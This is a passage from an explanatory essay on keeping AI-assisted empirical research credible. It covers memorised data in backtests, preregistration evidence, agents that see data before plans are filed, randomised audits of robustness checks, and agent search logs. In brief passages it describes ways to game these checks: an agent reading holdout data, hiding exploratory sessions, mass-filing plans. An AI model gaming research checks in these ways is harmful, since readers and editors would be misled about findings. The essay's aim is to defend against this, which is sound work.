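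A model may also fail to use what it remembers. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during 2022, without giving it any data, and its guesses correlated at 0.69 with the actual moves. For dates after its cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance. Yet when he had six models trade through 2020, 2022 and 2026, none of the 91 runs produced a significant alpha, even though every model's training text extended beyond 2022. A single run was too noisy to reveal a modest advantage, but the average alpha across all runs was slightly negative.

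For an agent that invents hypotheses, memory of published research may matter more than memory of prices. Liu and colleagues suggest that a future study could let the agent search for signals in an early period and test them on a later one. The agent would then get no feedback from the holdout. But the model was trained on decades of finance papers, including many that report which signals worked in the later period, so it could propose those signals without any feedback.

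Only 18% of the proposals that closely copied published anomalies succeeded, compared with 62% of new combinations, which the team finds somewhat reassuring. However, there were only 11 close copies, and the new combinations used familiar components. A health researcher who holds out one cycle of NHANES has the same problem if the model has read papers about that cycle.

### Keeping the future out

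Testing only on events after the training cutoff removes this kind of memory but leaves little data. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) points out that the test period shrinks with every new model, and that models with different cutoffs can't all be tested on the same period. With a year of returns, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 1, so even a very good strategy would be hard to tell from a lucky one.

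Telling the model to ignore what happened later is the easiest remedy, but it works poorly. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites evidence that such instructions only partly suppress later facts. Gao and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models often reproduced past economic figures almost exactly, and neither instructions nor masking reliably stopped them.

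Masking means hiding names and dates. Wang's masked runs replaced stock names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescaled all prices to start at 100. *From Knowing to Doing* goes further and checks the masking by trying ten ways to identify the hidden stocks. This is useful because a model might still recognise a pandemic crash from the shape of the price chart. But masking doesn't help when the model proposes a signal described in its training data, because the signal works whatever the stocks are called.

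Models trained only on older text also solve that problem, if their makers date the text correctly. But they are expensive to train and lack the abilities of the newest models. For economic statistics, *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* takes the most direct approach, collecting models' forecasts before the official figures come out.

### A protocol for backtests

A backtest applies a trading strategy to past data. In 2019, Rob Arnott, Campbell Harvey and Harry Markowitz published a protocol for researchers who use machine learning in backtests. It covers seven areas:

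- Have an economic reason for the strategy before looking at the data.
- Keep a record of everything tried, including failures and combinations of variables.
- Choose the sample in advance, along with the rules for cleaning the data and handling extreme values.
- Don't revise a strategy after seeing how it does in the holdout, and include realistic trading costs.
- Allow for changes in the market and for other investors copying the strategy, and avoid tinkering once it is live.
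- Prefer the simplest model that works, and understand why it makes its predictions.
- Reward careful research rather than winning backtests, and expect most ideas to fail.

AI research assistants make some of these rules easier to follow and others harder. A system like Gencay's can log every trial automatically, which few human researchers manage. An economic reason is weaker evidence now that a model can write one for almost any result. The rule about revising strategies is the easiest to break by accident, because an agent that can read the holdout file may use it while fixing an unrelated error.

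Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz also warned that a holdout taken from the past is never completely unseen, because researchers lived through that period. Someone who designs a strategy today knows that technology companies did well and that markets crashed in 2008, and can hardly avoid using that knowledge. In their view, only live trading gives a true out-of-sample test. The warning applies even more to a language model, which may have been trained on text about thousands of companies its user has never heard of.

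## Preregistration when the data already exist

A preregistration is a public, dated commitment to a hypothesis and an analysis, made before the results can be known. Live trading has a similar safeguard because nobody can look up next year's prices, but most of the data that AI research assistants work with already exist. Anyone can download NHANES or decades of share prices, and a coding agent can search them before its user writes a plan.

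### What a plan fixes

In the tutoring trial, 12 pupils changed schools during the year, and the researcher left them out after noticing that the benefit looked clearer without them. If she had filed a plan before the exam that said what to do with such pupils, her p-value would have been valid, because she would have run the same test whatever the scores were. In *How To Properly Preregister A Study* (2017), Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn describe p-hacking as a result of imperfect planning, which need not involve cheating.

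Preregistration can greatly reduce the share of findings that are false. In the earlier example of an agent that tried 100 closely related specifications of every hypothesis, committing to one beforehand would cut that share from about 68% to 36%, or to 22% if the plan also fixed the direction of the effect. A plan can't lower it much further, because planning doesn't make an implausible hypothesis more likely to be true.

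Preregistration depends on researchers filing the plan before they first look at the results, but a registry records only the filing. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study of a language model, registered its plan at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026 and published a hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone edited a single character. The hash shows that nobody rewrote the plan later, but it can't show what anyone had run earlier. The team therefore also described what it already knew when it froze the plan, and readers have to trust that description.

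### Registrations, plans and registered reports

Researchers use "preregistration" for commitments that vary widely in strength. The weakest is an online form that names a trial, its dates and its main outcomes. A pre-analysis plan also states which hypotheses the researcher will test, how she will define each variable, whom she will exclude and which statistical model she will run. Psychologists usually assume that a preregistration includes such a plan. In economics the plan is optional, and about half of the researchers who register a trial with the American Economic Association attach one.

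In a registered report, authors submit their introduction and methods before they collect data, while reviewers can still ask for changes to the design. If the editor accepts the study, the journal promises to publish it whatever the result, provided the authors follow their plan. Like a pre-analysis plan, a registered report limits the analyses authors can try, but it also removes much of the reason to try others and gets null results into print.

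### Positive results in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% success rate can't be the full record of what psychologists test. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had 80% power, only 80% of studies would succeed, and Scheel notes in *Positive result rates in psychology* that power in psychology is notoriously low.

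Chen's bound applies to registered reports because they include their failures. If 5% of false hypotheses pass by luck and 44% of all hypotheses passed, then at most about 11% of the positive results are false (5% ÷ 44%). The same calculation gives 5% for ordinary papers, but that figure is uninformative because nobody knows how many failures are missing. Even 11% is somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that researchers kept to their plans, and because Scheel and her colleagues counted partial support as positive, which gives a false hypothesis more than one way to pass.

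The choice of topics probably explains part of the gap between 96% and 44%. *Psychology, replication & beyond* describes an early collection of registered reports that retested well-known findings, such as the claim that recalling unethical behaviour makes a room look darker. The editors wanted findings of "uncertain truth value", and 10 of the 13 replications failed. According to *Registered Reports*, the editors accepted 14 of 36 initial proposals. A format that attracts doubtful hypotheses will produce many null results even if it has no effect on how researchers behave.

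Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 others on related topics from the same years. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effect sizes were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

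That comparison has problems of its own. For the preregistered studies, the team looked up the results of the registered hypotheses. For the other studies, it had to count nearly every test in the results section, including minor ones that the researchers may not have expected to succeed. This would lower the share of positive results in those studies and could hide a real benefit of preregistration. The preregistered studies also had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, although adjusting for sample size did not change the result. Finally, researchers chose whether to preregister, and more careful researchers may have been more likely to do so, which would make preregistration look better than it is.

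### Plans in economics

*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes preregistration alone from preregistration with a detailed pre-analysis plan. It covers 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Of the 314 articles, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan.

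One of their tests compares the number of results that just reach significance at the 0.05 level with the number that just miss it. Honest reporting should produce no sudden jump at the cut-off, so a surplus of just-significant results suggests p-hacking or selective publication. The share of results near the cut-off that were significant was about the same in preregistered and other trials. Among preregistered trials, that share was about 10 percentage points lower in those with a plan than in those without one.

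A second method estimates how much more likely journals are to publish a significant result than a non-significant one:

| Trials | Publication advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 times |
| All preregistered | 1.65 times |
| Preregistered without a plan | 2.09 times |
| Preregistered with a plan | 1.38 times |

The evidence is too weak to conclude that plans work and registrations don't. When Brodeur and colleagues compared trials that had a plan with trials that had never been registered, the difference at the cut-off was no longer significant. The original contrast may therefore owe as much to something unusual about the trials registered without a plan as to the plans themselves. There was also no difference at the looser 0.10 cut-off. They add that the link between plans and credibility might not hold if journals made plans compulsory.

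The weakness of registration alone is easier to explain. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if its authors had registered it before it ended, and only 29 of the articles had registered before the trial began. Some registrations listed "health outcomes", which leaves researchers much more choice than a specific outcome such as the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles were for outcomes missing from the registration.

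### When papers depart from their plans

A plan constrains a researcher only if somebody compares it with the paper. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison for 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science*. Two had followed their plans exactly, one disclosed every departure, nine disclosed none, and the rest disclosed some. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four manuscripts, 28% of those it checked, had either followed the plan or disclosed every change.

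Medicine has had registries for longer, and the problem persists there. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 earlier articles, nearly all about clinical research. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 50% to 75% in a secondary one. In one case the registered outcome was sharpness of vision after six months, and the published one was the rate of new short-sightedness over three years. The review was meant to count undisclosed changes, but most of the articles didn't report whether authors had disclosed them. Some of the studies may also have been registered late. The estimates therefore include harmless changes along with suspicious ones.

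Reviewers seldom look at preregistrations. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, cites an analysis of 201 preregistered articles in the PLOS journals, which found that only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration. It also cites a study of 459 preregistered psychology studies, of which 52% left out a registered hypothesis and 57% added a new one. Pointing reviewers to the registration may not be enough, since a trial of this approach at medical journals found no effect on discrepancies between registrations and published papers.

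### An agent that looks first

Brodeur and colleagues wrote their analysis plan after collecting the test statistics but, they report, before analysing them. Because they couldn't prove that the plan came before the analysis, they took the unusual step of asking readers to treat the study as exploratory.

An agent working on the NHANES health survey could test all 245,000 or so pairs of variables, find one with a p-value of 0.0001, and register a specific, well-argued plan to test that pair. Running the plan would be certain to "confirm" the hypothesis, because the agent has already seen the result. The registry would contain one plan and one success, so counting plans wouldn't reveal the earlier search.

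Embargoed data would help. A journal could require authors who use NHANES to file their plan before the next two-year cycle is released, then test it on that cycle. However many analyses the agent runs on the old cycles, a false finding would have only a 2.5% chance of being significant in the predicted direction in the new one. The agency that holds the data could also release the new cycle first with the outcomes shuffled, so that researchers could debug their code without learning any results. An embargo would delay research, and it wouldn't work for a dataset that will never be extended.

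When a gatekeeper controls existing data, such as hospital or tax records, access logs can provide much of the assurance that preregistration gives for new data. The data holder records when each user first opens the files, and a plan counts as a preregistration only if it predates that access. This fails if a colleague with earlier access tells the user something about the data, and it can't work for files that are already on thousands of computers.

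A coding agent's log is a weaker version of the same record. Agents tend to look at the data almost immediately, as they did in the minimum-wage experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues, so the log would usually show that a plan came too late. But a log covers only one session, so a user can let one agent explore the data and then ask a fresh one to write the plan.

### An agent that files hundreds of plans

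Now suppose the agent can't see the data. It files 400 plans, each for a different effect that doesn't exist, and waits for the new cycle. About ten will yield a significant result in the predicted direction by chance. Its user publishes those ten, each with a link to a detailed plan that is older than the data. Embargoes and logged access don't prevent this, because nobody looked at the data early.

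Whether registering many plans raises the share of false findings depends on what the plans contain. If they cover different hypotheses that are as plausible as the ones researchers tested before, the share stays the same. If they are 100 variations on one hypothesis, the user has p-hacked in advance, with the same effect as trying 100 specifications afterwards. Either way, readers will be misled if they take a preregistration as a sign that the author had one good idea and tested it.

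Registry-wide counts would deal with this by showing how many plans the same people had filed on the same dataset and how many had succeeded. Luck alone would produce about ten successes in 400 plans (2.5%). If 60 had succeeded (15%), then by Chen's bound no more than about 17% of those successes would be false (2.5% ÷ 15%), and readers would have good reason to take the findings seriously.

Registries already have some of the necessary tools. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes every registration public once its embargo ends. *What Does a Harness Repair?* could have kept its registration private until July 2027 but ended the embargo when the paper was posted. A registry could include private plans in its counts without revealing their contents. Someone determined to hide failures could still spread them across several registries or accounts.

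*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) relies more on disclosure. In its template, researchers state how many prompts and models they tried while developing the study and confirm that they haven't begun collecting data. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one is often legitimate, but readers should know, because the researcher may have picked the prompt that gave the expected answer. Vaccaro accepts that people can lie on the form but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier. Her argument is more convincing when other people can check the raw outputs.

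### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Some studies use a language model as the measuring instrument. A political scientist might use one to label thousands of speeches as populist or not, and then test whether populism has increased. She can adjust the prompt, the model or the settings until the labels produce the result she wants.

Vaccaro shows how much freedom this allows. She ran 2,430 versions of the same experiment to test whether models are prone to anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls a later estimate toward it. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported a strong human-like effect, no effect or a reversed one.

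Thomas, Gligorić and Shah proposed a remedy in 2026 that uses the rapid release of new models. It has four steps:

1. Develop the procedure on current models, including the prompt, the settings and the statistical test.
2. Preregister the procedure, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

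Nobody can tune a prompt to a model that hasn't been released, so the release date acts as an embargo.

The team tested the idea on questions with known answers. In one task, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The reviews are older than widely available language models, so the correct share is zero. The team counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI. In the other task, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries, each from two consecutive days, and said which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in 50% of the pairs, and the threshold for manipulation was 53%.

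The team tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. Some added a slanted prompt, such as one that described the dietary programme as promising. Others only changed the randomness setting or presented ten items at once. When a configuration manipulated one model, the team checked whether it also worked on the next model. It did not in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) in the review task and 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diet task.

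These rates should be compared with how often a configuration works on any model. In the diet results, 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration reached the threshold, compared with 27% among configurations that had worked on the previous model. Success on one model therefore barely helped predict success on the next, as the protocol requires. This weak relationship also suggests that many of the "manipulations" were luck, since a model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time.

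The review task is less reassuring, because 26% carried over, compared with 12% of all combinations. Some configurations therefore exploited a weakness that successive models shared. For example, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released one after another, all produced false AI labels when given ten reviews at once.

Most of this evidence was retrospective, so Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol by preregistering the experiment and waiting for the next eligible model, which was Grok 4.20. Of the seven configurations that had manipulated the previous model, six failed to carry over to Grok 4.20. The prediction held up, but with only seven cases the true failure rate could be from about a half to nearly 100%.

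A researcher trying to game the process could do slightly better than these averages. When the team simulated one who always registered the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far, at least 60% of the manipulations still failed. When the team instead created a real difference by altering the mix of diaries, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the same model did. The wait was also short, with a median of about ten days between eligible releases.

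Using a newer model without committing first would not give the same protection, because four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be manipulated by at least one of the 11 configurations. Secretly registering several configurations would also defeat the protocol. Someone who registered all 11 for the diet task before Grok 4.20 came out would have had three that worked, so registry-wide counts matter here too.

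The protocol's main limit is that it covers only studies in which a model produces the measurements, and the team tested it on just two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each. It can't help when an agent runs a regression on NHANES, because a newer model running the same code on the same people will get the same coefficient. It also doesn't provide new texts, so if populist speeches happen to be over-represented in the later years of a sample, every competent model will find the same increase.

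### Does preregistration discourage exploration?

Many researchers worry about losing flexibility through preregistration. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists, found that 54% of those who had never preregistered a study had this concern, and 45% feared that departing from a plan would damage their study's credibility. About 17% of those who had preregistered said this had happened to them. Unplanned exploration has led to important discoveries, including unexpected behaviour in AI models.

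Vaccaro replies that preregistration only requires researchers to label exploration as exploration. They can still report a surprising finding, and it will be more credible if they confirm it in a preregistered follow-up. Researchers can also change their plans. Van den Akker and colleagues had planned to include hypotheses that predicted no effect, but left them out after realising that they made the comparison unfair. They explained the change and reported the result with and without those hypotheses, and leaving them out made no difference.

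There is little sign that journals penalize preregistered work. In the same study, preregistered papers spent about as long in review as the others and received slightly more citations. But the sample contained only published papers, so it can't show how many preregistered studies editors rejected.

The objection is strongest where new data are scarce. Exploring NHANES with an AI agent takes an afternoon, but a preregistered follow-up may have to wait two years for the next survey cycle. Someone studying a rare disease or a single historical event may never get a second dataset. Requiring preregistration for every publishable claim would exclude such work, whereas labelling it exploratory lets readers use it with suitable caution.

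## Disclosing and auditing the whole search

To judge an exploratory finding, readers need to know how many analyses its authors tried. A result from the second analysis is much stronger evidence than the same result from the two-hundredth, but readers can rarely tell from a published paper which it was. Instead, authors usually provide a table of robustness checks, which repeat the main analysis with different controls, samples or methods.

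### Why a long table used to persuade

Robustness checks are for readers who would have analysed the data differently. The blogger hunchbox, in *Science is still persuasion*, imagines a reader who accepts 90 of the 100 decisions behind an estimate but would have made the other ten differently. The author can persuade her by showing that making those ten her way doesn't change the result. Another reader will object to a different ten, so referees ask for different checks.

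A long table also persuaded readers because it was hard to produce. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) reports that human teams in a large replication project led by Abel Brodeur (2026) spent an average of 13 active days reproducing an article and checking its robustness, even with the original data and code. An author with a false claim would have had to run a great many analyses to find a dozen that supported it, and most would have run out of time. A long table was therefore easier to produce for a true claim than for a false one.

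Making runs easy doesn't by itself destroy this signal. Vaccaro points out that the risk depends on both how easy it is to do another run and how many defensible choices there are. Machine learning researchers have long been able to run one more test easily, but standard test sets and metrics limit what they can vary. A coding agent working on a survey can also do more runs easily, and it has hundreds of choices.

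### Five favourable checks

The economist Gabriel Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, models what happens to the signal. A journal publishes a claim if the author submits at least k favourable tests. The author can try n tests and submit only the ones she likes. The editor knows that authors do this, and updates her belief accordingly:

belief that the claim is true = (prior × chance a true claim gets k) ÷ (prior × chance a true claim gets k + (1 − prior) × chance a false claim gets k)

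Suppose that 10% of claims are true, as in the earlier scenario, and that the journal asks for five favourable tests. The tests are independent, and each favours a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time.

| Tests the author can try | Chance a false claim gets five | Chance a true claim gets five | Editor's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 3 million | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.3% | nearly 100% | 98% |
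| 50 | 10% | nearly 100% | 52% |
| 100 | 56% | nearly 100% | 16% |
| 200 | 97% | nearly 100% | 10% |

An author who runs 200 tests of a false claim can expect about ten to favour it, and she needs only five. Reading those five then leaves the editor's belief where it started, even though the table in the paper looks exactly as it did in the first row. An editor who mistook the five tests for a random selection would put the odds at more than 100,000 to 1 in favour of the claim.

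*The Certainty Bound* (2026) reaches the same end point from a different set-up, in which a researcher tries specifications one after another and stops at the first significant one. If she has unlimited specifications and never publishes a null result, the probability that her finding is true falls to the base rate. But she can also stop after any non-significant test and publish a null result. If she did so half the time, a false hypothesis would produce a significant finding only about 9.5% of the time, however many specifications were available.

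In Sekeres's model, the journal can also separate true claims from false ones by requiring more favourable tests as testing gets easier. With 100 tries, a false claim would almost never get 40 favourable tests, while a true one almost always would. But to set that number, the editor has to know that the author could try 100 tests and not 1,000. The damage is also limited where few analyses are reasonable. If there are only 20, a false claim can't do better than the 0.3% in the table's second row.

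### Letting the editor choose

The alternative is for the editor to pick the tests. In Sekeres's audit, she draws r tests at random from the set of reasonable analyses and reveals them only after the author has submitted. The author or a referee then runs them. If y of the r tests are favourable:

odds after the audit = odds before × (power ÷ significance level)^y × ((1 − power) ÷ (1 − significance level))^(r − y)

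The odds start at 1 to 9. With the same numbers as before, each favourable test multiplies the odds by 16 and each unfavourable test divides them by 4.75.

| Audit result | Editor's belief |
|---|---|
| No audit | 10% |
| 1 of 1 favourable | 64% |
| 2 of 2 favourable | 97% |
| 2 of 3 favourable | 86% |
| 1 of 3 favourable | 7% |

The number of tests the author tried doesn't appear in the formula, because her search didn't affect which tests the editor drew. Two favourable tests drawn by the editor are stronger evidence than five chosen by an author who could try 50. How many the editor needs depends on how much harm a mistake does. If publishing a false claim does four times as much harm as publishing a true one does good, the editor should publish when her belief that the claim is true reaches 80%, so two favourable tests out of three would be enough.

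Ideally, the editor would favour the more informative tests, but if she always asks for the same few, authors will choose claims that pass them. It is harder to prepare for a test drawn at random from all reasonable analyses.

Assuming that the tests are independent overstates how much an audit can reveal. If the reasonable set instead contains 100 closely related specifications whose t-statistics have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, about 4% of false claims will be significant in more than half of them, compared with about 81% of true ones. Learning that most of the 100 are significant therefore multiplies the odds by only about 21, not much more than the 16 from a single audited test, and raises the editor's belief that the claim is true to about 70%. The audit can correct for the author's selection of results, but not for chance patterns in the dataset that affect most of the specifications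 together. Sekeres acknowledges that independence is unrealistic and suggests counting only effectively independent tests.

### From 50 checks to 7,000

Before this model, Sekeres and Nic Fishman of Harvard had tried to quantify the problem in a working paper. According to a summary by the blogger dyb, *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap* estimated that coding agents make testing about 172 times cheaper. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, took 14 minutes to reproduce a paper's baseline result, whereas the fastest human reanalysis in a set of 41 papers had taken 40 hours.

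The median paper in Fishman and Sekeres's data reported 50 regressions. If the cost of searching fell by a factor of 172, a journal that wanted to keep the false discovery rate at 5% would have to ask for 6,994 favourable checks. Nobody could referee that many, and Fishman and Sekeres don't propose requiring them. They offer the figure as a sign that counting checks no longer works.

According to dyb, the figures come from two samples of economics papers. For 39 papers, the pair compared the agent's t-statistics with those from independent human reanalyses, and most matched to within 0.5. They then used 5,793 specifications from about 100 papers to estimate how strong the evidence is for typical claims and how closely a paper's specifications are related.

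The ratio of human time to agent time could easily be a few times larger or smaller. It would be about 450 using the average human time of 13 days, at eight hours a day. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) found that agents took an average of 8 to 35 minutes per paper, depending on the system, to rebuild published results without the original code. For the slowest of those systems, the ratio would be about 70 using the same 40 hours of human time. The required number of checks grows roughly in proportion to the ratio, so it would still be in the thousands.

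The statistical model behind the 7,000 is at least as fragile. It sorts claims into three groups by strength of evidence and treats the weakest group, 62% of the total, as false. Yet the typical t-statistic in that group is about 1.6, whereas estimates of nonexistent effects should centre on zero. A claim in that group would pass an ordinary test about 36% of the time, just like a real effect in a study with low power, so the group probably includes some real but weak effects. The model also counts every claim in the strongest group as true, although a coding error or a flawed design can produce a very large t-statistic.

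The estimated correlation between specifications is another weak point. It is about 0.15, which implies that 100 specifications contain nearly as much information as 85 independent ones. But about 65% of the variation in t-statistics was between papers rather than within them. Some of that variation is luck shared by every specification that uses the same data, and a model that attributes shared luck to a true effect will overstate how informative additional checks are. The sample was also narrow, since it included only papers from the American Economic Association's journals and only one randomised trial.

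The working paper also concludes that asking for more disclosed results works better than tightening the significance threshold, because authors respond to a tighter threshold by searching longer. For example, a t-statistic hurdle of 3 works well when authors search 100 closely related specifications, but it becomes less effective as the search grows.

### Fixing the set before anything runs

Fishman and Sekeres propose that researchers commit to the whole set of analyses in advance. Their system, as dyb describes it, has four steps:

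1. Before running anything, an agent writes a machine-readable list of the reasonable ways to analyse the question, covering samples, controls, models and so on.
2. A second agent checks the list and edits it.
3. The system runs only the specifications on the list and records a hash of the outputs, so that later changes would be visible.
4. Another agent compares what ran with what was on the list and flags any departures.

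A preregistration usually commits the author to one analysis path. A precommitted set of paths includes those she would rather not report, so readers can see how many paths in the set support the claim, and an editor can audit a random sample of them. It would also give the m-value a comparison set chosen before anyone saw the results.

The list has to be machine-readable because prose leaves too many details unspecified. When Kohler and colleagues gave agents the text and data of 48 social science papers, some details were missing from the text. In one case, the agents had to guess whether party code 100 or 200 stood for the Democrats. They guessed differently and got different results. A plan written in prose would leave an author free to make the same kind of choice.

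The system could not handle two of the 41 papers in the human benchmark, one built around a structural model of the economy and one that used restricted data. It also can't rule out that the author explored the data before writing the list. Preregistration has the same problem with NHANES.

### Who decides what is reasonable

An author who has already explored the data can rig the list without leaving anything out. Suppose there are 20 reasonable specifications, of which eight support her claim. If an editor audits three at random, there is about a 5% chance that all three will support it. The author then adds 80 small variations on the eight, such as slightly different age cutoffs. Each may be defensible, and each also supports the claim. Now 88 of 100 specifications support it, and the chance rises to about 68%.

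The editor could counter this by drawing an outcome first, then a sample, then a set of controls, and giving each substantially different option the same chance, however many variations of it the author listed. She would still have to decide which options differ substantially. An independent agent could write the list instead, but agents tend to make similar choices, so its list could omit the same important control that the author left out.

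Sekeres gives three requirements for the set of analyses. It must be defined before the results are known, or by a procedure that others can check. It must also be broad enough to include the choices a sceptical but reasonable reader would make, and narrow enough that every analysis addresses the same claim.

The last two requirements are in tension. If a minimum-wage increase reduces employment among teenagers, an analysis of adults may find no effect, and this would not refute the claim. Even if the tutoring trial drops only the 12 pupils who changed schools, the question changes slightly, from the effect of offering the app to all the pupils to its effect on those who stayed. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) proposes a measure of such differences called the robustness radius. It estimates how far the quantities in the robustness checks are from the one in the main analysis,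 taking into account that the estimates are uncertain and related. An editor could use it to identify checks that test something too different from the claim, but she would still have to decide how much difference to allow.

Readers may not need to agree on which specifications to include if they can see which choices matter. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) plots all the estimates for each of ten papers in order of size. Under each estimate, a grid shows which option the analysis used for the three choices that most often overturned the published result. A reader who thinks one of those options is indefensible can ignore the estimates that depend on it. Seeing the choices is more useful than learning that 70% of specifications agree, because that percentage depends on how many versions of each idea somebody listed.

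### When the hypothesis itself was selected

A complete and fair set of specifications covers only one hypothesis. If an author can try J false hypotheses and each has a probability p of passing the journal's test, then:

chance that at least one passes = 1 − (1 − p)^J

If a hypothesis must get favourable results in at least five of the 20 independent tests described earlier, a false one passes only about 0.26% of the time. But an author who can search through 1,000 false hypotheses has a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes, even though the editor sees all 20 results for that hypothesis.

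Requiring ten favourable tests instead of five would solve the problem if the tests were independent, but in practice a false hypothesis that passes under one specification by chance is more likely to pass under others. If the correlation between specifications were 0.9, about 40 of the 1,000 false hypotheses would be significant in more than half of their specifications. An author could submit any of these with a full list of analyses, and a random audit would usually support her claim. Novy-Marx and Velikov's pipeline chose the signals for its papers in much the same way.

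According to Sekeres, once journals police the choice of checks, authors can select the set of analyses, and once journals police that, authors can select the hypothesis. A registry with a fixed list of hypotheses and a fixed set of tests for each would prevent both kinds of selection, but somebody would have to decide what goes into it, and authors would try to influence that decision. When a hypothesis comes from a large search, a holdout or a correction for the number of hypotheses tried offers more protection than any number of checks on the selected hypothesis.

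### Logs of the search

Correcting for a search requires knowing its size, and an agent can record everything it runs. The finance paper *Conformal Kelly* (2026) discloses such a record. An agent tried 200 configurations on 1,511 days of data over three sessions, testing about 25 distinct hypotheses. The paper's confidence intervals don't allow for this search, as it states, but readers can make a rough allowance. If all 200 configurations were useless and independent, the best would have an expected t-statistic of about 2.8. Bonferroni's correction would require a p-value below 0.002 for 25 tests or below 0.00025 for 200. The right standard probably lies between the two, because many configurations were variations on one idea.

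The paper argues that a large disclosed search followed by a small, sealed, preregistered test is better evidence than an undisclosed human search of the same size. The sealed test is the main reason this is convincing. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, uses the same combination. Agents search for better ways to combine economic forecasts, a log records each attempt, and the methods they find are tested on data the agents never see. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) found that agents' own verdicts on whether returns were predictable had high false positive rates. It similarly suggests that the agent document its search and submit a forecast, and that the researcher then apply a prespecified comparison rule to data the agent has not seen.

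Luo and colleagues' experiment with an AI reviewer showed that logs also help reviewers who have no holdout data. But even a perfect log leaves out the analyses an agent would have run on different data, so selective replay reruns the agent.

Runs that the author never discloses are harder to deal with. Suppose a researcher opens ten sessions and has each one test a false hypothesis once, using a slightly different specification. With a correlation of 0.9 between the tests, there is about a 13% chance that at least one is significant. If one is, she can submit only the log from that session, which truthfully records one planned test and one significant result. To prevent this, a rule would have to require the logs of every session on the project, not just one, and someone other than the author would have to be able to count the sessions. A university or AI company could count the sessions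 run on its own accounts, but not those run with an open-weight model on the researcher's own computer.

Even complete logs from one team omit other teams' searches of the same data. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* covers 324 papers that reuse just 13 natural experiments, or about 25 papers for each. These are events, such as a change in the law, that affect some companies and not others. If 25 teams each ran one honest, independent test of an effect that didn't exist, there would be a 72% chance that at least one found something significant, and nothing in that team's log would look suspicious. Counting published papers gives a minimum for the size of the collective search, since it misses teams that found nothing and gave up.

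An organisation that holds confidential data could require researchers to run their analyses on its own server, as some already do with tax or hospital records. It could then log every specification from every team and publish the total for each outcome. Nobody can keep that count for public files such as NHANES.

### What authors have to hand over

The economics and political science journals in Brodeur's project require authors to share their data and enforce the rule, which many other journals don't. Nearly all the papers in the sample came with cleaned data and code. Others can use these to rerun the published analyses, but the files needn't include analyses the authors dropped. Requiring authors to share agent logs too would extend disclosure to the search behind the published results.

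A short statement about AI use is no substitute for disclosing the whole search. Sekeres's paper discloses that he used AI for brainstorming and editing, which is informative enough for a theoretical paper with no data. But an empirical researcher could write that she used AI for data analysis whether she ran two specifications or two thousand. A reader who wants to correct for the search needs at least the number of sessions, the prompts and every specification that ran. *What Happens When Science Becomes Faster Than Peer Review?*, by elmerdata, describes a 2026 position paper in which Belinda Mo goes further and argues that research workflows should be observable by default.

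Several of the top five economics journals are trying out Refine, an AI tool that looks for errors in finished papers, according to a column quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026). One of its creators says it finds problems in at least a third of papers that had already been refereed at top journals. The column also raises the concern that some good papers have so many appendices and robustness checks that even the most dedicated referee can't check them all. An AI tool would help with those papers, but it can't find analyses that were discarded and left out of the paper.

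Authors can use such tools too. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts automated checks for basic integrity, such as whether the stated results can be reproduced and the citations exist, but objects to treating robustness or preregistration as sufficient proof of good science. If a journal accepted papers based on an automated robustness score, an author could have an agent score hundreds of candidate claims and submit the one that scored highest. Because that score would itself be the result of a search, the journal would need the log of that search as well.

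## Reproduction, replication and the capacity to check

Most of the safeguards described so far aim to stop false findings from being published. Other researchers can also check findings after publication, and AI research assistants have made some of these checks almost as easy as producing the findings. But the checks that catch chance patterns need new data and are often as slow as ever.

### What each kind of check can find

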